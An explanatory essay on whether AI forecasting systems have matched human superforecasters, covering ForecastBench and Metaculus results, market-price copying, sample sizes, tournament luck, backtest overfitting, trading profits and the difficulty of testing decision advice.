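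On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The best system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another language model then weighs their reasoning and produces a final probability. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

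AI systems reached parity a few months earlier than projected, but the projection was for language models with simple prompts and no access to news. The July leaders were complete forecasting systems, so their results don't continue the projected trend. Part of the improvement comes from what developers built around the models.

The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear in about 41% of samples. The test therefore gives no reason to think they differ, but it doesn't prove they are equal, because a small sample tends to produce high p-values even when the difference is real.

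The institute pointed out that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time and that the results could shift as more questions resolve. It also said that the evidence is more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results yet.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post objected that comparing a single model with superforecasters' median forecast favors the superforecasters, since a crowd's median is usually more accurate than its individual members. The objection was fair for GPT-4.5 but applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

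### Good Judgment's objections

The strongest public criticism has come from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and would lose business if AI could replace them. Its *Not So Fast*, published a week after the July announcement, objected that the institute was comparing a 2024 snapshot of human forecasting with AI systems that keep improving. The institute had already conceded this. Good Judgment expects another round of the same kind to produce only a newer snapshot that would also become outdated, and would prefer a continuing contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts.

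Good Judgment also argues that the snapshot doesn't show superforecasters at their best. They had many questions and little time, mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts. According to the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, an average of about eight people answered each question, while even a basic client order gets 16 or more. The company cites randomized trials in which teams of forecasters beat individuals. The parity claim therefore compares AI systems with the median of a few superforecasters working quickly and separately. That is still a high standard, but a client who pays for a full team should get better forecasts.

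Early rankings have also reversed. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators said AI had caught up. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters. In July the institute said its analysis of past rankings suggested early results were robust, and it expected many of the 17 new leaders to stay ahead on dataset questions. The spring reversals are still a good reason to wait for the main leaderboard, which also includes market questions.

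Good Judgment reported in April that superforecasters were well ahead of the nearest AI system on market questions, with a Brier Index of 80.3 against 75.8 (equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059). Dominus reports that Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters on June 29 and scored 76.6 in August, against their 75.6.

The superforecasters' index fell by almost five points without any change in their forecasts. The institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions to every forecaster's adjusted score before converting the total to the index. As harder questions resolved, this average rose by 37% and everyone's index fell, so index values from different months can't be compared directly. The superforecasters' adjusted score was about −0.017 throughout, and Cassi's was −0.022 in August, so the AI system leads by only about 0.005 on the Brier scale.

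Good Judgment also doubts the institute's claim that market questions test judgment about unusual events. It points to examples in the institute's announcement, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can answer both largely from historical data, as they can dataset questions. Developers now know the templates and data sources for dataset questions and can tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters saw those questions for the first time in 2024.

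### Scoring well by copying the market

A system that repeats the market price will forecast about as well as the crowd without any skill of its own, and GPT-4.5 seems to have done almost exactly that. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. It was still the best language model on market questions, although several newer ones existed. The comparison of 0.101 with 0.081 is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4.5 could forecast on its own.

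In July, Good Judgment complained that the institute's new announcement didn't discuss systems that copy market prices. The institute's scoring partly addresses this by subtracting the market's error, so a system can rank above the market only by beating it. But a system that copies the price can still rank above one that forecasts independently and does slightly worse, and a reader of the leaderboard couldn't tell which system was copying.

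Dominus calculated that, in August 2026, a forecaster who submitted every price from the prompt unchanged would have had a Brier Index of about 70.9 on market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that.

The institute's own tests of plain models show how much the price helps. On the same questions, the models' median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 0.5, and 68.1 with it. That is still below the score for copying the price, so on average the models made a good forecast slightly worse. These models had no news or other tools, so the figure of 51.5 doesn't apply to a system like Cassi's.

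Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, to see whether any reliably beat the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came close. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. Even if none of those had a real advantage, about two would look significantly better by chance at the usual threshold.

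Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled out Cassi's system for ranking first on many of the same questions.

The headline claim that no entry beat the price it was given is also slightly inaccurate. The test uses the adjusted score, which compares each forecast with the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 on the 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both. An entry could therefore have improved on the price it was given and still failed the test. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because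 tournament systems have tools. A system that can search the web could indeed look up that price.

The superforecasters had the market prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations. On their 57 resolved questions, they had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. Dominus found that this result hardly changed after adjusting for the possibility that they got questions on which the market was easier to beat. Forecasters generally do better against the market when its price is near 0.5.

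Nobody outside the companies knows how much the current leaders copy market prices. For several anonymous entries near the top, between 40% and 67% of forecasts are within half a percentage point of a market price. But about half of all market questions have a price below 5% or above 95%, and on those an independent forecaster would often be close to the price anyway.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, which started with the November 2024 decision and controlled for the model's training cutoff. The AI system matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters beat the market. The company concludes that an AI system tied to market prices will follow the market when it overreacts. The test supports this for only one system on one subject, and the sample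 is small because the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus offers a cleaner comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions at about the same time. It has run tournaments for AI systems, which it calls bots, since 2024. In February 2026 it combined these tournaments with a leaderboard of plain models under the name FutureEval (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus compares the AI systems with a team of Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their past accuracy on the site.

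*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, reported the results for spring 2026. Metaculus scored 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers, on 297 questions, and ten Pros answered a random selection of 99. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a share listing by mid-March. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which addresses part of Good Judgment's complaint about *ForecastBench*. The bots then had the last 90 minutes before the question closed, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

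To form a bot team, Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros hadn't answered and took the top ten. This matters because choosing the ten best on the shared questions would have rewarded lucky guesses. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

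If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 66%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.66), or about −9.5. Zero means that the teams did equally well. The last column of the table converts each average score back into a ratio of probabilities:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros significantly ahead? | Bots' probability for the outcome, relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 89% |
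| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 99.7% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The Pros were ahead in all six seasons, but in the last two the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. For spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been somewhat worse than the Pros or slightly better. The change between spring and summer wasn't significant either. Good Judgment's July statement that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin" relied on results that Metaculus has since superseded.

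This is better evidence of near-parity than the *ForecastBench* result, because it doesn't depend on a chain of older models or on forecasts from 2024. The two results also agree, which makes a large error in either less likely.

Individual Pros still have an advantage over individual bots, though it is shrinking. In spring, nine of the ten Pros would have finished ahead of every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Someone using a single bot should therefore expect worse results than the team score suggests. Adding more bots doesn't solve this, because a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten.

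The plain models are further behind. Metaculus runs many models with one standard prompt, and the best of these came 2nd of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026, because other developers had learned to build better systems around the models. In February, Metaculus projected that plain models would pass the Pros by mid-2027, which is consistent with teams of the best bots matching the Pros in 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the gap between plain models and specialised systems at about six months. He also writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions, though the Metaculus results support only the claim that they equal them.

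### An earlier parity claim from a backtest

The developers of the AIA Forecaster reported parity with superforecasters in 2025, based mainly on a backtest. Several language-model agents search for information and make separate forecasts, and a supervising model reconciles them. The system then applies a statistical correction to the resulting probability. On two rounds of *ForecastBench* questions that had already resolved, it had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median.

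A minor leak could explain a margin of 0.003. If the answers to 3% of the questions had leaked, and those questions were of average difficulty, the score would have improved by about that much. The developers found later information in 1.65% of the search results. In Murphy's backtest, a similar share of leaked results affected 18% of the questions for which the system had searched the web, so a low rate per page isn't very reassuring. But a leaked page may contain only a hint, and nobody has shown that these pages improved the score.

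The developers also ran a live test on 64 prediction markets in August 2025. The system had a Brier score of 0.100, but the developers acknowledged that 64 questions were too few to show whether its accuracy differed from the market's. No superforecasters took part, so the test couldn't confirm the main claim about how the system compares with them.

Human forecasters still led in live tests that year. The Pros had their largest lead over the bots in the second quarter of 2025, and in October the superforecasters were ahead of every model on *ForecastBench*. The AIA Forecaster may have been better than those bots and models, but the first live results to support parity with top forecasters came in 2026. Anyone who accepted the backtest as proof before then would have done so without support from live tests.

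### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots compete on one leaderboard. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won it for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, the winner was a bot built by Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. An AI system that the newspaper doesn't name came second, people came third and fourth, and FutureSearch's system came fifth. Preseen missed the top five.

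AI systems took three of the top five places in a contest with hundreds of entrants, which is an impressive result. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that the company's system had earlier come third in the spring Cup and that AI systems had held five of the top ten places during the summer contest.

But the Cup is a weak test of who forecasts best. It is a single contest with hundreds of entrants and a four-month horizon, so luck can strongly affect who comes first. The people who enter aren't necessarily the best available. Scores also depend on how long a forecast stays close to the truth, which favors entrants who answer early and update often. A bot can do that for every question at any hour, but most people don't have the time. Telling the Future calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head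 contests. The Cup shows that good AI systems can compete with strong amateurs under its rules. The comparison with the Pros is better evidence about accuracy because it uses shared questions and fixed times.

Some developers have also made money by betting. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi had gained 6% since June, from a starting value of $100,000. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, turned $35 into $1.9 million in seven months. These gains are consistent with Dominus's finding about market prices, because a trader can choose to bet only where the system disagrees with the market, whereas an entrant in *ForecastBench* has to answer every question. But newspapers report the winners, and we can't infer much from a few successes without knowing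 how many people lost money with similar systems.

### What the questions leave out

All these scores depend on which questions the organizers ask. In the original design of *ForecastBench*, Karger and colleagues took the same number of questions from each source, even though the RAND Forecasting Initiative had 18 in the bank and Polymarket had 915. Two of the five data sources, FRED and Yahoo Finance, provide economic and financial figures, so about two fifths of the dataset questions came from those subjects. Equal sampling spreads the test over several fields, but it doesn't weight them by how much people need the answers.

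Good Judgment would rather let decision-makers nominate the topics. It says its clients mostly ask about situations with little data or changing conditions, and most need a range of possible outcomes with reasons. *ForecastBench* has so far used only yes-or-no questions, though the institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026. FutureEval is already broader, with 31% of its spring questions requiring a number, 13% offering several options, and topics ranging from elections to nuclear risk.

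Both tests mostly measure short-range forecasting. FutureEval's questions resolve within a few months. *ForecastBench* asks about dates up to ten years away, but its deadlines jump from one year to three, and the first three-year forecasts, from July 2024, won't come due until July 2027. So neither the superforecasters' dataset score nor any AI system's includes forecasts made more than a year ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but he told the Hindustan Times that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

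Easy questions are also common. About half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%, so a large part of the score comes from events that the crowd considers nearly settled. A system can do well on those by recognising that little is likely to change. Cases in which the crowd is confidently wrong are better tests of judgment, but even a large benchmark contains few of them.

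## How much does a good forecasting score prove?

A forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes can still get a good score by luck. Most of the question sets described so far are too small to detect the differences that people argue about, and the effective sample is even smaller when many questions depend on the same event. Luck is also likely to have raised the top score in a large field, and the score of any system that its developer picked as the best of many versions.

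### How many questions are enough

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one's Brier score is truly better by 0.01 on average. On a single question, their scores usually differ by much more. If the first says 0.60 and the second says 0.45, the first does better by 0.14 if the event happens and worse by 0.16 if it doesn't. Testers therefore have to detect an average difference of 0.01 when the differences on single questions have a standard deviation of perhaps 0.15.

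The standard formula, which appears for example in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), gives the number of questions they need:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *σ*² / *Δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the differences and *Δ* is the true average difference. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *σ* at 0.15 and *Δ* at 0.01, the formula gives 2.80² × 0.15² / 0.01², or about 1,760 questions. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

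The table turns the formula around and shows the smallest difference that a question set could reliably detect, if its questions were independent and the standard deviation were 0.15:

| Questions | A set of about this size | Smallest detectable Brier difference |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | Superforecasters' resolved market questions on *ForecastBench* | 0.056 |
| 64 | The AIA Forecaster's live test | 0.053 |
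| 287 | Wang and colleagues' backtest | 0.025 |
| 914 | Halawi and colleagues' test set | 0.014 |
| 7,000 | None of those described so far | 0.005 |

The 0.005 in the last row is Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark that uses Polymarket questions, estimates that detecting an edge of 0.02 over the market price takes about 350 predictions. The formula above gives about 440, or 350 if testers check only for an edge and not for a deficit.

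All these figures assume that both forecasters answered the same questions. If they answered different ones, the difficulty of the questions no longer cancels out. In that case, if each forecaster's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, each would have to answer about 9,800 questions before testers could detect a difference of 0.01 between their average squared errors.

### Questions that depend on the same events

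The formula treats every question as a separate piece of evidence. But a jump in the oil price could settle questions about inflation, interest rates and airline shares. If one forecaster expected the jump and the other didn't, the first would score better on all of those questions because of a single good judgment.

To allow for this, statisticians group related questions into clusters and estimate the correlation *ρ* between the score differences of two questions in the same cluster. With *m* questions per cluster, a test needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many questions, because each question's score difference is correlated with those of *m* − 1 others. For clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 8,500 questions instead of 1,760.

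Adding questions to the same clusters barely helps. At this correlation, 20 related questions are worth about 4.2 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth just under 5. Testers learn much more by adding questions on new topics and dates.

The correlation that matters when comparing two forecasters is between their score differences on different questions. If both gave nearly the same answers to the oil-related questions, the jump in oil prices would affect both scores about equally and hardly change the comparison.

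Testers rarely know the correlation. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a study of how to plan AI evaluations, reports that small trial runs usually estimate it too imprecisely, and that the standard corrections understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters. With only one cluster, no calculation can show how much the result would vary between clusters. Wang and colleagues' questions all share one as-of date, so they can't show how different the ranking would have been in a calmer or more turbulent summer.

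### Betting everything on one election

Forecasters can also gamble when many questions share a cause. Suppose one election decides the answers to 100 questions, and each side has an even chance of winning. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 every time and scores 0.25 whoever wins, where lower scores are better. A gambler picks a side and answers every question 0 or 1 as if that side had already won. The gambler is equally likely to score 0 or 1, so they beat the honest forecaster half the time, even though their average score of 0.5 is twice as high. If a second gambler backs the other side, one of the two gamblers always beats the honest forecaster.

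Paleka and colleagues give a less extreme example. A hidden coin flip determines whether a series of later flips will come up heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. The honest forecast for each later flip is 0.5, but one gambler always says 2/3 and another always says 1/3. The gambler who guesses the hidden flip correctly has an expected Brier score of 0.222, and the other has 0.333. The gamblers average 0.278, slightly worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25, yet over 100 flips the honest forecaster would come first only about 4% of the time.

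Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the chance that each was right. He also preferred predictions that few of his rivals had made.

Forecasters can be tempted to misreport even when the questions are unrelated. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament in which 31 people estimated five numbers, each giving a range of likely values. One of them knew the true ranges. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting them honestly, and 17.3% of the time when misstating the width of the range on two questions. Distorting a single answer helped much less once a tournament had about ten questions.

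There is no evidence that AI systems gamble on purpose, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models are consistent enough to do it well. But a system can benefit without intending to gamble. If its training makes it overconfident that one party will win, and that party wins, it scores as well as a system that gambled on that party deliberately.

### The winner of a large field

In a large field, somebody has probably been lucky in this way. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions. Their typical errors in judging the true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. If two contestants' errors differed by 5 points, the more accurate one scored better about 75% of the time. Yet the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate of the 300, and the most accurate contestants never won.

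The near-perfect forecasters all gave almost the same answers, so they got almost the same score. The less accurate ones gave more varied answers, and a few happened to err toward the actual outcomes. On 100 even-chance questions, for example, a perfect forecaster scores exactly 0.25. Someone who answers 0.4 or 0.6 at random averages 0.26 but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among 20 such people, there is a 96% chance that at least one will.

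Aldous found this result only when the field included near-perfect forecasters. When even the best contestants made sizeable errors, better ones were more likely to win, though their advantage was smaller than he had expected. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, which is unrealistic because contestants read the same news. AI entrants may share even more of their errors, since many developers build on the same few models. Shared errors reduce the number of separate chances for an entrant to get lucky.

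Even among equally good entrants, the leader will look better than it is. Suppose 100 of them answer 500 independent questions, and luck makes their average scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 / √500, or about 0.007. The luckiest of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average, so the leader's score would be about 0.017 better than its skill justifies. That is more than three times Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions.

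The simplest check is whether top forecasters do well again on new questions. Superforecasters have passed this check in a study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, quoted by Aldous, in which top performers stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions for two more years. AI systems have had less time to build such a record. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Preseen's system came third in the spring Metaculus Cup but was 40th partway through the summer Cup. Two other AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again at that point. Each season has only about fifty questions, which is too few to tell how much good luck in spring or bad luck in summer contributed to Preseen's fall.

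### Tuning a system on the past

The same problem arises without any rivals when a developer tries many versions of a system and keeps the best one. Backtests make this easy because, as the Hindustan Times notes, a company can wipe its bot's memory and run it on the same past questions as often as it likes. The developer still remembers which changes raised the score.

Finance researchers call the result backtest overfitting. The chosen version fits accidents of the test period that won't recur. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how few attempts this takes. They measured trading strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return in excess of a safe investment's return, divided by the variability of the returns. A strategy without skill has a true ratio of zero, but if a researcher tests ten such strategies on one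 year of data, the best will show a ratio of 1.57 on average. Seven independent attempts on two years of data, or 45 on five years, are enough to produce a useless strategy with an apparent ratio of 1.

They also generated 1,000 days of random share prices and tried 8,800 monthly trading rules, varying the day of purchase, the holding period and two other settings. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero, because the test did not adjust for the other 8,799 rules.

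The same arithmetic applies to forecasting. Suppose a developer tries 50 prompts on 287 questions, and luck gives each prompt's average Brier score a standard deviation of 0.006. If all the prompts are equally good, the best will appear to improve the score by about 0.013. The apparent improvement is smaller if the prompts are similar, about 0.009 if the 50 amount to only ten independent attempts.

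The version that did best in a backtest may still be the best one, even if its score is exaggerated. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), Bailey and colleagues therefore count a selection process as overfitting only if the version that wins the backtest can be expected to rank below the median version on new data. To estimate how often the winner ranks that low, they repeatedly divide the past record in two, choose the best version on one part and see where it ranks on the other.

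The usual precaution is to set aside some questions for a final test, as Halawi and colleagues did. Bailey and colleagues consider this inadequate because small samples leave too little data for either development or testing, and because the final test doesn't account for how many versions were tried before it. The developer also remembers the test period. Someone who knows that a long strike surprised forecasters during that period may tell the system to give strikes more weight, which will then improve its score on the reserved questions too. Training cutoffs and search filters can't stop this leak because it comes through the developer.

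### Remedies

Testing a system on several separate periods makes it harder to score well by luck. Paleka and colleagues stress that each period needs its own as-of date. As of September 2024, for example, questions about 2025 and questions about 2026 both depended on the coming US presidential election, so a system tested on both from that date could score well twice with one lucky guess. A gambler who bets on a different even-chance event in each of five periods has a 1 in 32 chance of being right every time, but if all 173 bots in Metaculus's spring tournament had gambled like this, about five would have had perfect records.

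Developers of new models can rarely use this remedy fully, because the few months since the training cutoff are usually not enough for several separate periods.

Another remedy is to register forecasts, or the whole method, before the outcomes exist. Bailey and colleagues praise two finance researchers who presented a trading strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. *Foresight Arena* automates a similar process. Each AI system submits a coded fingerprint of its forecasts to a public blockchain before the deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards. Anyone can check the forecasts against the fingerprint, so nobody can change a forecast after the event.

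Registration doesn't prevent a developer from entering many systems and advertising only the best. Anyone can join *Foresight Arena* under a new address, so one developer could enter 32 systems that guess at random and have a good chance that at least one wins five times in a row. The record has to link all of a developer's entries.

Testers can also correct for the number of entrants. The simplest method divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. If 100 entrants each face the same benchmark, each one must pass at the 0.05% level, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 4,200 independent questions instead of 1,760. Holm's method is slightly less demanding. It tests the strongest result at 5%/100, the next at 5%/99 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The software library *evalci* (2026) can apply Holm's method to every pair of models, which means 4,950 comparisons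 for 100 entrants.

This works only if testers know how many attempts there were. They can count the entrants on a leaderboard but not the versions that developers discarded before entering. Bailey and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge the risk of overfitting in a backtest that doesn't report the number of trials.

Organizers can reduce the incentive to gamble as well. Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, so that entrants gain from improving their expected score rather than their chance of coming first. They admit this won't help if the publicity for first place is worth more than the prize. They also suggest requiring entrants to answer every question. Otherwise, a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 can expect to improve its average by skipping every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even when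 it knows that probability exactly.

### Turning $35 into $1.94 million

Trading profits may seem more convincing than any score, because a trader can't make money just by copying the market price or betting on past events. The best-known case is Theo Summer, the Preseen co-founder who turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. The Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

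He multiplied his money by about 55,000. If market prices were fair and trading were free, an unskilled trader would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this, whatever the strategy. A trader could get close to that chance by staking everything on each of about 16 even bets in a row. If a million people had each tried this with $35, about 18 would have succeeded. The Straits Times reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and Polymarket, but most presumably don't keep staking everything they have. Nobody has reported how many people tried, so we can't calculate how surprising it is that one succeeded.

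Knowing how he bet would help more. A record of sixteen all-or-nothing bets could easily be the luckiest out of a very large number of records. But a trader without skill who made 3,000 independent even bets, each with 5% of his money, would have only about a 1 in 20 million chance of the same gain. Astral Codex Ten writes that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets every week. If Summer's system traded that way, skill is a much better explanation than luck, but none of these reports lists his bets.

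Even if Summer's profits came from skill, his AI's forecasts may not have been exceptionally accurate. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were now competing for the rest. This suggests that he profited by finding badly priced markets before others did, which takes speed and persistence but only requires forecasts that are more accurate than those prices.

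Smaller profits are weaker evidence of skill. FutureSearch's 6% gain on $100,000 would be impressive if it came from thousands of small, unrelated bets. If it came from 100 even-money bets of $1,000, a trader without skill would do at least as well about 31% of the time. A good run can also hide a losing strategy. For example, a trader might repeatedly pay 95 cents for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, when the true probability is 94%. The trader would lose a cent per contract on average but have a 54% chance of winning all of the first ten bets.

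A trial with a fixed list of traders avoids the problem of unknown failures. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe one called *Prediction Arena*, in which six leading language models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. A specialised system may trade much better than a general model, so these results don't refute Summer's. But the gap in losses between the two platforms suggests that profits depend on much more than forecasting skill.

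For this reason, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prefer to score every forecast by its gain over the market price. Paleka and colleagues would still like developers to trade for profit, provided they report the results in detail by topic and time horizon. Profits show that someone was willing to trade at the price the forecaster claims to have beaten.

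## Can advice about decisions be backtested?

Testers can backtest advice only if they can find out how each option would have turned out. For most past decisions they can't, because only the result of the chosen option is known. They can find out the other results in a few settings, such as markets the adviser doesn't influence, randomised experiments and games that can be replayed. In the largest replayed-game test so far, most language models predicted the direction of an action's effect better than chance, but they misjudged its size so badly that predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

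The question matters because people rarely want a probability for its own sake. Telling the Future argues that decision makers can do little with the probability of a single outcome unless they also know what would make that outcome more or less likely and how the alternatives compare.

### The option nobody took

Suppose testers collect 100 past decisions, each between two options, and ask an AI advisor what it would have recommended on the day of the decision. In 70 cases it recommends the option the decision maker chose, and 49 of those decisions succeeded. In the other 30 it recommends the alternative. The decision makers succeeded in 12 of those 30, so 61 of the 100 decisions succeeded overall.

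The advisor gets credit for the same 49 successes, because it would have made the same choices. Nobody knows what its advice would have achieved in the other 30 cases. Its total could be anywhere from 49, if every alternative had failed, to 79, if every alternative had succeeded. So the advisor could be much worse or much better than the people it was tested against.

The outcome of the option someone chose doesn't show how the other option would have turned out. A company that lost money by entering a market might have lost more by staying out, and a patient who recovered after surgery might have recovered without it. The failure of the real choice is therefore not enough to count a disagreement as a win for the advisor. Counting that way would give the advisor 18 of the 30 disagreements and a total of 67.

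Collecting more decisions doesn't narrow the range. With 10,000 decisions in the same proportions, the advisor's success rate could still be anywhere from 49% to 79%, because the width of the range equals the share of cases in which the advisor disagreed with the real choice. An advisor that always endorses the real choice has a precisely known success rate but is useless. The range gets wider the more often an advisor disagrees with what people did.

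Testers can narrow the range by assuming how often the alternatives would have succeeded. If they assume between 30% and 60% of the time, the advisor's total lies between 58 and 67. That range still includes 61, and people who disagree about a decision will probably disagree about the assumption too.

The advisor's disagreement was a useful warning, since the real choices succeeded 70% of the time when it agreed with them and 40% when it didn't. This is evidence of forecasting skill, which testers could measure better by asking the advisor for the probability that the real choice would succeed. It isn't evidence that the alternatives were better, since every option may have been poor in the 30 cases where the advisor disagreed. Leakage would produce the same pattern, because a model that remembers which decisions failed can disagree with those.

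### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Even when testers know the results of both options, a single case is a poor guide to whether the advice was good. A decision is good if it was the best choice given what people could know at the time, and it can still turn out badly because of bad luck.

Suppose a hurricane has a 20% chance of hitting a town. Evacuating costs $10 million, and a hit without an evacuation costs $100 million. Staying put has an expected cost of $20 million, so the town should evacuate. But the hurricane misses four times out of five, and the evacuation then looks like a waste. If testers counted how often each recommendation turned out best, an advisor that always recommended staying would be right 80% of the time.

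Adding up the costs over many decisions corrects this. Across 100 such towns, always evacuating costs $1 billion and never evacuating costs about $2 billion. But by the formula in the previous section, the cost of staying varies so much that testers would need about 125 independent decisions to detect the difference reliably. Few kinds of major decision come up that often under similar conditions.

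Another approach is to have experts grade the advice without knowing what happened. This removes luck from the grade, but it measures agreement with the experts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which language models' ratings of start-up pitches correlated at 0.52 with venture capitalists' ratings. The paper points out that the models and the venture capitalists could share the same biases, so their agreement doesn't show that either was right.

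### Conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a recession next year. A conditional forecast gives that probability assuming something else happens, such as a change of government. A causal forecast gives how much an action would change that probability, other things equal, which is what a decision maker needs.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) writes the three probabilities as P(*Y*), P(*Y* | *X*) and P(*Y* | do(*X*)). The "do" means somebody imposes *X* from outside. In P(*Y* | *X*), *X* comes about in the usual way, so a forecaster who learns that *X* happened also learns something about the conditions that led to it.

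Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone in 2025 asking whether a Democratic victory in the 2026 US elections would make a bad economy in 2027 more likely. A weak economy in 2026 would help the Democrats, who are in opposition, and could also continue into 2027. The numbers in this table are invented, and they assume that the election has no effect on the economy at all:

| Economy in autumn 2026 | Chance of this | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
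|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Strong | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Two thirds of Democratic victories happen in a weak economy, compared with a quarter of Republican ones. The correct conditional forecast of a bad 2027 is therefore 50% if the Democrats win and 25% if the Republicans do. A voter who took these forecasts as advice would vote against the Democrats, even though the causal forecast is 40% whichever party wins.

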